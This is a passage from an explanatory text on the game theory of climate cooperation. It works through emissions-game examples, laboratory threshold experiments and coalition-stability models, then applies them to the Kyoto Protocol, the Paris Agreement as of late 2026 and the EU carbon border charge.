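For example, suppose there are four identical countries. If a country's emissions are *a*, measured in millions of tonnes, its last tonne is worth 100 − *a* dollars to it. Each tonne does $10 of damage to each of the four countries, including the one that emits it.

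1. Without an agreement, each country emits until its last tonne is worth $10, which happens at 90 million tonnes. Dutta and Radner call this outcome "business as usual".
2. The four do best together if each stops when its last tonne is worth $40, the damage to all of them. That happens at 60 million tonnes.
3. Cutting from 90 to 60 million tonnes costs each country $750 million in lost benefits and saves it $1,200 million in damage, a gain of $450 million per period.
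4. A country that returns to 90 while the others stay at 60 gains $450 million in that period. If the others then return to 90 for good, it loses $450 million in every later period.

The threat, a version of grim trigger, therefore sustains the best cuts if δ is at least 0.5. Less patient countries can sustain smaller cuts of up to 60δ million tonnes each, which is 12 million if δ is 0.2. Dutta and Radner prove that countries can do better than business as usual whatever their discount factors, and can reach the best outcome for the world if they are patient enough.

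They also fitted the model to data. In their baseline, the best outcome requires cuts of 8 to 10 per cent from business as usual in developed economies and 28 to 34 per cent in China and developing economies. The threat can sustain these cuts everywhere except Eastern Europe, where Russia and Ukraine would have to cut by 39 and 40 per cent but the threat can sustain only 20 and 19 per cent. In the model, the threat sustains smaller cuts in countries that would suffer less if the others emitted more.

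These results are probably too optimistic. In the model, damage rises linearly, which rules out catastrophes, and this version also holds population and technology constant. Dutta and Radner find that the more two countries differ in the damage they suffer, the lower their total payoff under the threat. Some equilibria also have "greenhouse traps", in which countries keep the stock low if it starts low but have no incentive to reduce it once it is high.

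As in the token game, all the countries would gain by forgiving a breach. In the harshest punishment that Dutta and Radner find, the other countries emit even more than under business as usual for one period. They then move to an equilibrium they prefer, where the offender has a permanently lower emissions quota. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, propose a milder rule that keeps the total cut unchanged. A country that falls short must cut more in the next period, and the others cut correspondingly less. In the four-country example, a country that cuts by 20 million tonnes instead of 30 gains $250 million. If it then has to cut by 45 million while the others cut by 25 million each, it loses about $710 million in that period. The others gain from the penalty, so they have no reason to waive it, but the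 offender still has to accept the larger cut.

### Slow detection

A threat deters free riding only if other countries notice a breach and respond soon enough. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a dollar next year is worth 1/1.03, or about 0.97, today. If the response takes five years, the relevant δ is 0.97⁵, or about 0.86. A five-year delay is realistic, since the Kyoto and Paris agreements both use commitment periods of that length (Harstad 2020, *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*).

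| Years before others respond | δ at 3% a year | δ at 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the four-country agreement survives detection delays of up to 23 years, so slow detection alone is unlikely to rule out cooperation. But it adds to other problems. A five-year delay gives a δ of 0.86, which falls to 0.69 if the agreement has only an 80 per cent chance of surviving changes of government over those five years. Doubts about the other players also matter. The risk-dominance test for the four-player token game requires a δ of 0.89, so a five-year delay would fail it even without the political risk.

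### Catastrophic thresholds

If warming beyond some point would cause a catastrophe, avoiding it is a threshold good, and one country's contribution may decide whether the threshold is met. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether the fear of a large loss makes people cooperate. They gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it did not, everyone lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version.

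| Chance of loss if the group fails | Kept if everyone gives €20 | Kept on average if nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Students responded to the risk, but half the groups failed even when success was worth five times as much as giving nothing. The groups that failed came close, raising €113 on average.

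People also cooperate less when the reward comes later. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a version of the game in which each member of a successful group earned a €45 bonus. Seven of ten groups succeeded when the bonus came the next day, and four of eleven when it came seven weeks later. None of eleven groups succeeded when the money went towards planting trees, which would mostly benefit future generations.

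The players in these experiments knew the threshold. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, 2012) examines what happens when players don't know it. Each of ten players could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each player €0.05, but everyone lost €15 if the total fell short of the threshold.

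With a known threshold of 150 chips, everyone giving 15 chips is an equilibrium, because a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses over €15. Making the loss equally likely to be anything from €10 to €20 changes little, since the average is still €15. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip in that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the usual €0.05 added, an expensive chip returns €0.20 to the giver and €2 to the group, so players again face the linear dilemma, with an m of 0.2.

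The experiment supported this reasoning. Groups that knew the threshold generally cooperated, whether or not they knew the size of the loss, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports similar results from another experiment, in which every group that knew the threshold succeeded. Uncertainty made success less likely, especially when players did not know the probabilities of different thresholds. Groups did better if members showed early that they were willing to contribute.

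Cooperation also depends on how uncertain the threshold is. With the payoffs in the 2012 experiment, an expensive chip pays for itself if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), tested groups on either side of such a dividing line and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. Better climate science could therefore help countries cooperate, but only if it narrowed the range enough. People still contribute more with an uncertain threshold than with none, though often too little to avoid the catastrophe.

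Governments have agreed on temperature targets such as 2°C, but they can agree on a target without knowing where a physical threshold lies. The experiments are also much simpler than climate negotiations, because a student pays only a few euros and speaks for nobody else, whereas a government has to win support at home.

### Is free riding the main obstacle?

Some political scientists think domestic political conflict explains weak climate policy better than free riding does. Climate policy reduces the value of coal mines, oil fields and the businesses that depend on them, so their owners and workers have strong reasons to resist it. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argue that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do or whether a treaty limits free riding. They add that much of the evidence for free riding fits domestic conflict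 equally well. *Global climate policy beyond the Paris Agreement* also argues that international climate rules pay too little attention to obstruction by opponents of climate action.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that models of collective action do not imply that countries must copy one another's policies or do nothing without a treaty. The four-country example supports this. If a country ignored climate damage, it would emit 100 million tonnes. Under business as usual it emits 90, because it counts the damage to itself. It makes this cut without a treaty and regardless of what the others emit. Free riding explains why it cuts only to 90 instead of 60. Evidence that countries act alone therefore does not refute the theory, unless they cut by more than their own benefits justify.

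Some may do so. Agarwala and Tol note that the European Union's carbon price is much higher than their national estimates. That price is hard to reconcile with selfish governments if the estimates are right, but it would be easier to explain if climate damage were much larger than estimated or emissions cuts had substantial side benefits.

Studies of public opinion have mixed results. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten major emitting countries. Unconditional pledges raised support for ambitious policy abroad, but pledges conditional on action by other countries did not. So people do respond to other countries, though bargaining offers may not persuade them. *The social dilemma of climate policy* describes a survey of 604 people in Germany and the United States. Even people worried about climate change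 were reluctant to support policies at home if they believed people in the other country opposed them. This resembles conditional cooperation, but it is only a correlation, and people who dislike a policy may assume that others do too.

A better test would compare policies that impose similar costs on the same groups but differ in who benefits. Coal plants, for example, emit carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide, and the sulphur dioxide does much of its harm nearer the plant. Limits on either gas impose costs on the same companies, workers and towns. If domestic opposition is the main obstacle, a government should find the two limits about equally hard to pass when they cost the same. If free riding is the main obstacle, limits on carbon dioxide should be weaker, especially in countries with a small share of the global benefit. The comparison would have to allow for timing, since cleaner air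 brings benefits much sooner than a cooler climate.

Researchers could also study cases where the strength of domestic groups changes but a country's share of the benefit does not, as when a large coal industry closes for unrelated reasons. A sharp rise in climate ambition would then favour the domestic explanation. Both explanations could still be true, because when a country keeps only a small part of the benefit from its emissions cuts, supporters of climate policy have smaller gains to weigh against opponents' losses.

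## Climate treaties

No world government can make countries cut their emissions, so a climate treaty binds only the countries that choose to join. Economists study this choice with a two-stage participation game. First, every country decides independently whether to join. The members then choose the emission cuts that maximize their joint payoff, while each outsider maximizes its own. The basic model assumes that members keep their promises, so a country can free ride only by staying out. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, trace the game to a 1983 study of business cartels. The usual test of whether a treaty will last comes from the same study, which defines a coalition as stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

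### An all-or-nothing treaty

Suppose each of 100 countries can make a single emissions cut, which costs it 1 and brings 0.06 to every country, so m is 0.06 and r is 6. A country that acts alone loses 0.94. If a treaty has n members, each cut is worth 0.06n to them in total, so they make the cuts only if 0.06n is at least 1, which requires at least 17 members.

With 17 members, each gains 17 × 0.06 − 1 = 0.02. If one leaves, the other 16 stop cutting because they would each make a net loss, and the country that left gains nothing. Each of the 83 outsiders gains 1.02. An outsider that joined would gain only 18 × 0.06 − 1 = 0.08, so none joins. Larger treaties are unstable because any member can leave and still benefit from the others' cuts.

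If all 100 countries took part, each would gain 5, for a total of 500. The stable treaty produces a total gain of 85, and nearly all of it goes to countries that don't join. In general, a stable treaty has 1/m members, rounded up.

| m | Gain per country if all 100 cut | Members of the stable treaty | Gain per member | Share of possible world gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2 | 34 | 0.02 | 34% |
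| 0.06 | 5 | 17 | 0.02 | 17% |
| 0.15 | 14 | 7 | 0.05 | 7% |
| 0.30 | 29 | 4 | 0.20 | 4% |

When cuts are worth more relative to their cost, a smaller group of countries is enough to make cutting worthwhile for its members, so fewer take part. Karp and Simon point out that cheaper technology can therefore do harm in this model. If the cost of a cut falls from 1 to 0.85 while m stays at 0.06, the stable treaty shrinks from 17 members to 15, and the world's gain falls from 85 to about 77. The problem disappears only if the cost falls to 0.06, when every country gains by acting alone.

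### Why three countries

Most countries can choose how much to cut their emissions, and each further tonne usually costs more to cut than the last. In the example from the previous section, a tonne of emissions does $10 of damage to every country, and a cut of q million tonnes costs q²/2 million dollars. A country acting alone cuts 10 million tonnes. Each member of a treaty with n members cuts 10n million tonnes, because it counts the damage to all of them.

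Karp and Simon split the effect of joining into two steps. For a country that becomes the nth member, they are:

1. It raises its own cut from 10 to 10(n − 1), the level of the existing members. This costs more than the country gains from it, and the net loss is 50(n − 2)² million dollars.
2. All n members then cut another 10 each, because they now count the damage to one more country. The new member gains 100n from these extra cuts and pays 50(2n − 1) for its own, a net gain of 50 whatever the size of the treaty.

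A country therefore joins if 50 ≥ 50(n − 2)², so n can be at most three. The third member exactly breaks even, and the model assumes that an indifferent country joins. Changing the damage per tonne or the slope of the cost curve multiplies both sides by the same amount, so the limit is always three.

With four countries, a treaty among three of them leaves each member $200 million better off than under business as usual and the outsider $600 million better off. The outsider would gain only $450 million if it joined. A treaty of three achieves two thirds of the possible world gain when there are four countries, 12 per cent when there are ten and 0.1 per cent when there are a hundred.

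Barrett concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. Karp and Simon describe a wider consensus that treaties are ineffective "precisely when the potential gains from cooperation are large". They also cite three laboratory studies from 2009 that found moderate support for the prediction of low participation.

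### Punishments that nobody wants to cancel

Barrett reached the same conclusion with a second model, in which countries meet repeatedly and can punish a breach. Under grim trigger, all the countries would gain by forgiving a breach, so Barrett required the agreement to be renegotiation-proof. In the usual version of this condition, the players must never all prefer to drop the punishment and start again.

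The all-or-nothing example shows how this limits a treaty. Suppose one member fails to make its cut. In the next round it must cut while the others withhold theirs, and then cooperation resumes. During the punishment, each of the others gets 0.06 from the offender's cut. If they forgave the offender and all n members cut, each would get 0.06n − 1. That is 0.02 with 17 members, so they prefer to punish, but 0.08 with 18, so they prefer to forgive, and the limit is again 17 members.

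A larger treaty can survive if fewer members punish a breach. Suppose all 100 countries belong and only 16 withhold their cuts after another member breaches the treaty. Each of the 16 saves 1 and loses 16 × 0.06 = 0.96, so they prefer to punish. The other 83 lose 0.96 each and would rather cancel the punishment. Full cooperation is therefore renegotiation-proof if cancelling requires everyone's agreement, but the 83 could easily afford to pay the 16 not to punish.

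Both punishments also work only if countries are patient. The offender saves 0.94 and loses 0.96 one round later, so the discount factor δ must be at least 0.98. If a round lasts five years and countries discount at 3 per cent a year, δ is 0.86, and the punishment would have to be longer.

### Costs, contracts and domestic politics

Later researchers dispute the prediction of tiny treaties by changing one assumption at a time. Karp and Simon, who change the cost curve, prove that the limit of three holds when benefits are constant and the marginal cost of cuts rises at a constant or increasing rate. But they argue that real cost curves often flatten because countries can choose between technologies.

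Suppose each country burns coal and emits one unit, which does 1 unit of damage to every country. Switching to solar power removes all of a country's emissions at a cost of 10.3. If solar is the only alternative, the stable treaty has 11 members. If gas is also available and removes half the emissions at a cost of 0.55, a solar treaty with 20 members is stable. Each member gains 20 − 10.3 = 9.7. If one leaves, the other 19 do better by switching from solar to gas, and the leaver gains only 19 × 0.5 = 9.5. The larger treaty is stable because its members can credibly respond to a departure by switching to gas.

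This result is fragile, as Karp and Simon acknowledge. If solar costs 10.04 instead of 10.3, the only stable treaty is one in which two countries use gas. They also show that, in the example with rising costs, a flatter cost curve can make a treaty with any number of members stable. But for all 100 countries to join, the curve would have to become about 9,600 times flatter beyond a certain point.

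In a 2016 model, Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad vary what a treaty can regulate. Countries in the model both cut emissions and invest in green technology. Very few countries join a treaty that can regulate both, but the coalition can be much larger if the treaty can regulate only emissions. Harstad explains the model step by step in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*.

The reason is a hold-up problem. A country with more green technology will have to accept deeper cuts in the next negotiation, so it invests little when that negotiation is near. If a country that should have joined stays out, the members expect it to return, so they sign a short agreement instead of locking in a long one without it. They invest less under the short agreement, which harms the country that stayed out. This threat is credible because the short agreement is in the members' own interest. It requires the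 members to choose the treaty's length after they know who has joined. Even then, smaller coalitions are also possible. The model also suggests that frequent renegotiation can discourage investment, although it lets countries update their targets.

Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, let members put less weight on one another's welfare than on their own. The same change is easy to make in the example with rising costs. If each member puts a weight of a on the others' payoffs, it cuts 1 + a(n − 1) times as much as it would alone, and a treaty is stable up to

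n = 1 + 2/a

members. With a = 1 this gives the usual three. With a = 0.1 it gives 21, and with a = 0.02 all 100 countries can belong. In each of these treaties, members cut about three times as much as they would alone, so the largest treaty does the most good. It still achieves only 4 per cent of the possible gain, although this is over thirty times as much as the treaty of three.

Colombo and colleagues also let countries join or leave at any time. When the game has a fixed end, membership grows as the end approaches, but members stop cooperating before then, and sooner under looser treaties. Looser treaties still produce more welfare overall. The result on membership depends on the model. Colombo and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Santiago Rubio and Alistair Ulph in which membership shrinks as pollution builds up. They also describe a model in which countries decide in each period whether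 to keep the existing coalition. Countries break up small coalitions in the hope of something better, but they keep large ones if they are patient enough.

A government may also join a treaty to bind its successors. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, study governments that want future cuts but prefer to leave the cost to whoever is in office then. Let β be the extra weight, between 0 and 1, that a government applies to everything after the present. It is lower when power changes hands often and parties disagree strongly about how to spend money. Let e be the harm that a tonne does to each foreign country, as a fraction of the harm it does at home. A treaty is then stable with up to

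n = 2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/e²)

members, rounded down. For a mostly local problem with e = 0.1 and β = 0.7, this gives nine members. But Harstad and Kessler set e to 1 for climate change, and the formula then gives three however short-sighted the governments are. Cleaner air at home would lower e, but even at e = 0.5 the limit with β = 0.7 is still three. The theory therefore explains treaties on wetlands or sea turtles, which are among their examples, better than it explains a climate treaty.

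### What different designs do to incentives

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have joined. If the all-or-nothing treaty required all 100, every country would be pivotal and would lose 5 by refusing. But the threat to abandon the treaty is weak, because if one country refused, the other 99 could each still gain 4.94 by going ahead without it. A minimum of 17 is credible but would not add members, because the stable treaty already has 17.

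Under pledge and review, each country chooses its own target and the others review it. Countries have little reason to stay out, since joining commits them only to what they choose. But they also have little reason to pledge more than they would do anyway, unless others respond to a weak pledge. In the model with partial cooperation, this corresponds to a low a, with wide membership and small cuts.

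A common carbon price gives countries a reason to propose deeper cuts than they would make alone. Suppose four countries agree to adopt the lowest price any of them proposes, and a tonne of emissions does $5, $10, $10 and $15 of damage to them respectively. Acting alone, each cuts until the last tonne costs as much to cut as the damage it would do to that country, so they cut 5, 10, 10 and 15 million tonnes. Under a common price of p dollars, each cuts p million tonnes. A country that raises the price by a dollar pays for another million tonnes of cuts and benefits from four million. Each therefore proposes four times its own damage per tonne: $20, $40, $40 and $60. The price is set at $20, total cuts double from 40 to 80 million tonnes, and every country gains.

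The best price for the four together is $40, but at that price the first country would be $187.5 million worse off than with no agreement. The others could compensate it and still gain. Countries would also need a way to enforce a common price, and a government can weaken it by subsidizing the industries that pay it.

Trade penalties act directly on countries that stay out. In 2015 William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club", whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. The penalty for staying out grows with the size of the club. If each member's tariffs reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.02 in the all-or-nothing example, a club of 17 reduces it by 0.34, which is less than the 0.94 the outsider would lose by joining. Once the club has 47 members, joining is at least as good as staying out, and all the remaining countries have reason to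 join. This calculation leaves out retaliation and the cost of the tariffs to members. In Nordhaus's simulations, fairly low tariffs attracted most of the world at moderate carbon prices, but high carbon prices were much harder to sustain.

### Experiments on commitments

Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels tested the idea of a common commitment in 2021. Their subjects negotiated contributions to a public good that was worth more to some than to others, and nobody had to take part. Some groups negotiated a single commitment for everyone, while in others each person made an individual commitment. The groups with a common commitment cooperated more, and did so whether the experiment enforced the agreements or the subjects had to sustain them on their own. The four-country example suggests why, since an individual promise costs its maker money, while a higher common commitment also raises what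 everyone else gives. Agreements without outside enforcement are closer to those between governments, which no international body can force to comply.

Under the Paris Agreement, countries are supposed to make each new pledge more ambitious than the last, an approach often called a ratchet. In a 2023 study, Marius Alt, Carlo Gallier and colleagues tested a strict ratchet using a public goods game in which players could never lower their contributions. The rule did more harm than good, probably because players could no longer respond to free riding by giving less. If three players in the token game start by contributing 20 tokens each and the fourth contributes none, the three cannot give less later, so cautious players start low. The Paris ratchet is looser, because a government can miss its target or leave the agreement.

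John Duffy, Jack Ochs and Lise Vesterlund reported in 2007 that people contributed more in total when they could give over several rounds than when they had only one. The usual explanation is that smaller steps let people respond to one another, but contributions also rose when players could not respond to one another. The result gives only weak support to the idea that more frequent climate pledges would build trust.

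### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the clearest counterexample to the prediction that treaties will be small or shallow. Every country eventually joined, and together they eliminated nearly all production of the chemicals. But its incentives were unusual. An American government study at the time found that the United States would gain even by acting alone, because the cuts were cheap and would prevent many cases of skin cancer. For such a country, m is above 1 and there is no dilemma. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and rich countries later paid poorer ones for the cost of switching. The treaty's success supports the case for trade penalties and payments, but it is unclear how much it would have achieved without the large national benefits.

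Cutting greenhouse gases costs far more, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave countries weaker incentives. According to Harstad's lecture notes, 35 countries committed to cutting emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels in the protocol's first period, from 2008 to 2012. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and large developing countries had no targets.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. If the delay is five years and the cost per tonne stays constant, a discount rate of 3 per cent a year makes the penalty 1.12 times the original saving (1.3 × 0.86), just enough to deter a breach. At 7 per cent, it is only 0.93 times the saving. A country could also avoid the penalty by leaving, and Canada announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty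 but took no targets for the second period.

The countries that remained bound by their first targets all met them, some by buying credits from others. Some of the targets required no effort, because emissions in Russia and Eastern Europe had already collapsed with their heavy industry in the 1990s. The 35 countries outnumber the three in the simple model, but models with partial cooperation predict a treaty with many members and small cuts.

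### The Paris Agreement in late 2026

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated national targets with pledges, and nearly every country joined. The United States left for a second time on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the underlying UN climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). In the all-or-nothing model, the loss of one member ends a stable treaty, but most of the other Paris members carried on. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new pledges, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from that month's climate summit. The other members may have carried on partly because the pledges depend so little on one another.

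The pledges are far too weak to meet the agreement's goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The table compares them with what the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) considers necessary, according to the agency's summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The second row allows warming to peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C before it returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

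| Path | Change in emissions from 2025 to 2030 | Change from 2025 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Current pledges, if countries keep them | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |
| Lowest remaining path back to 1.5°C | −18% | −45% |
| Path that stays below 2°C | −11% | −24% |

Under the pledges, emissions in 2035 would exceed the 1.5°C path by 16 billion tonnes, more than a quarter of the 58.4 billion that the world emitted in 2025. They would exceed the 2°C path by 6 billion tonnes. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

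The world will warm by 2.6°C this century if countries keep their pledges and by 2.8°C under current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), which also draws on the UNEP report. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives 2.6°C and 2.7°C. On either estimate, the targets for 2030 and 2035 require little more than governments are already doing, as the theory of pledge and review predicts.

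Governments make more ambitious promises about the more distant future. Adding binding long-term targets lowers Climate Action Tracker's warming projection to 2.1°C, and adding every announced target lowers it to 1.9°C. This fits Harstad and Kessler's account, in which governments want cuts but prefer their successors to make them. A government also gives up little by promising cuts that others will have to deliver.

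The agreement may still have done some good. The draft from the summit credits it with lowering expected warming from more than 4°C, on some projections made before 2015, to about 2.6°C. That comparison cannot separate the treaty's effect from other causes. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but also notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Countries would have adopted some of this technology without a treaty once it became cheap. The outlook has also not improved lately. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) projected 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept their pledges, and expected the American withdrawal to add about 0.1°C.

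The November summit, COP31 in Antalya, did not strengthen the process. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that countries failed to agree on the main political declaration. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for insisting on a reference to the transition away from fossil fuels. They write for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and other participants may see it differently. They also report that countries could not agree on guidance about what a pledge should contain. This may matter more for the incentives to cooperate, because pledges that take different forms are hard to compare, which makes it hard to tell who is free riding.

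### The European border charge

The European Union's carbon border charge is the closest existing measure to a trade penalty for weak climate policy. Since January 2026, it has covered emissions from making imported goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertilizer. Importers pay roughly what a European producer would pay for the same emissions, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. Under rules adopted in 2025, they start buying the certificates that cover their 2026 imports in February 2027, so it is too early to measure how the payments affect other countries' policies.

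The charge is much narrower than the tariff in Nordhaus's club. A country that sells a tenth of its steel to Europe could adopt its own carbon price and collect the money on that tenth itself, but the price would normally apply to the other nine tenths as well. The country could also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without reducing its emissions. The charge does protect European producers from competitors who pay nothing for their emissions, which makes it easier for Europe to keep a high carbon price.

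The European charge has also caused resentment. Chatterjee and Kung report that many developing countries at COP31 objected to unilateral trade measures and named this one. If those countries retaliate or refuse to cooperate on other matters, the penalty could cost the club's members more than the simple model allows. If they instead adopt carbon prices to keep the revenue at home, the charge could draw them into a club without negotiations.
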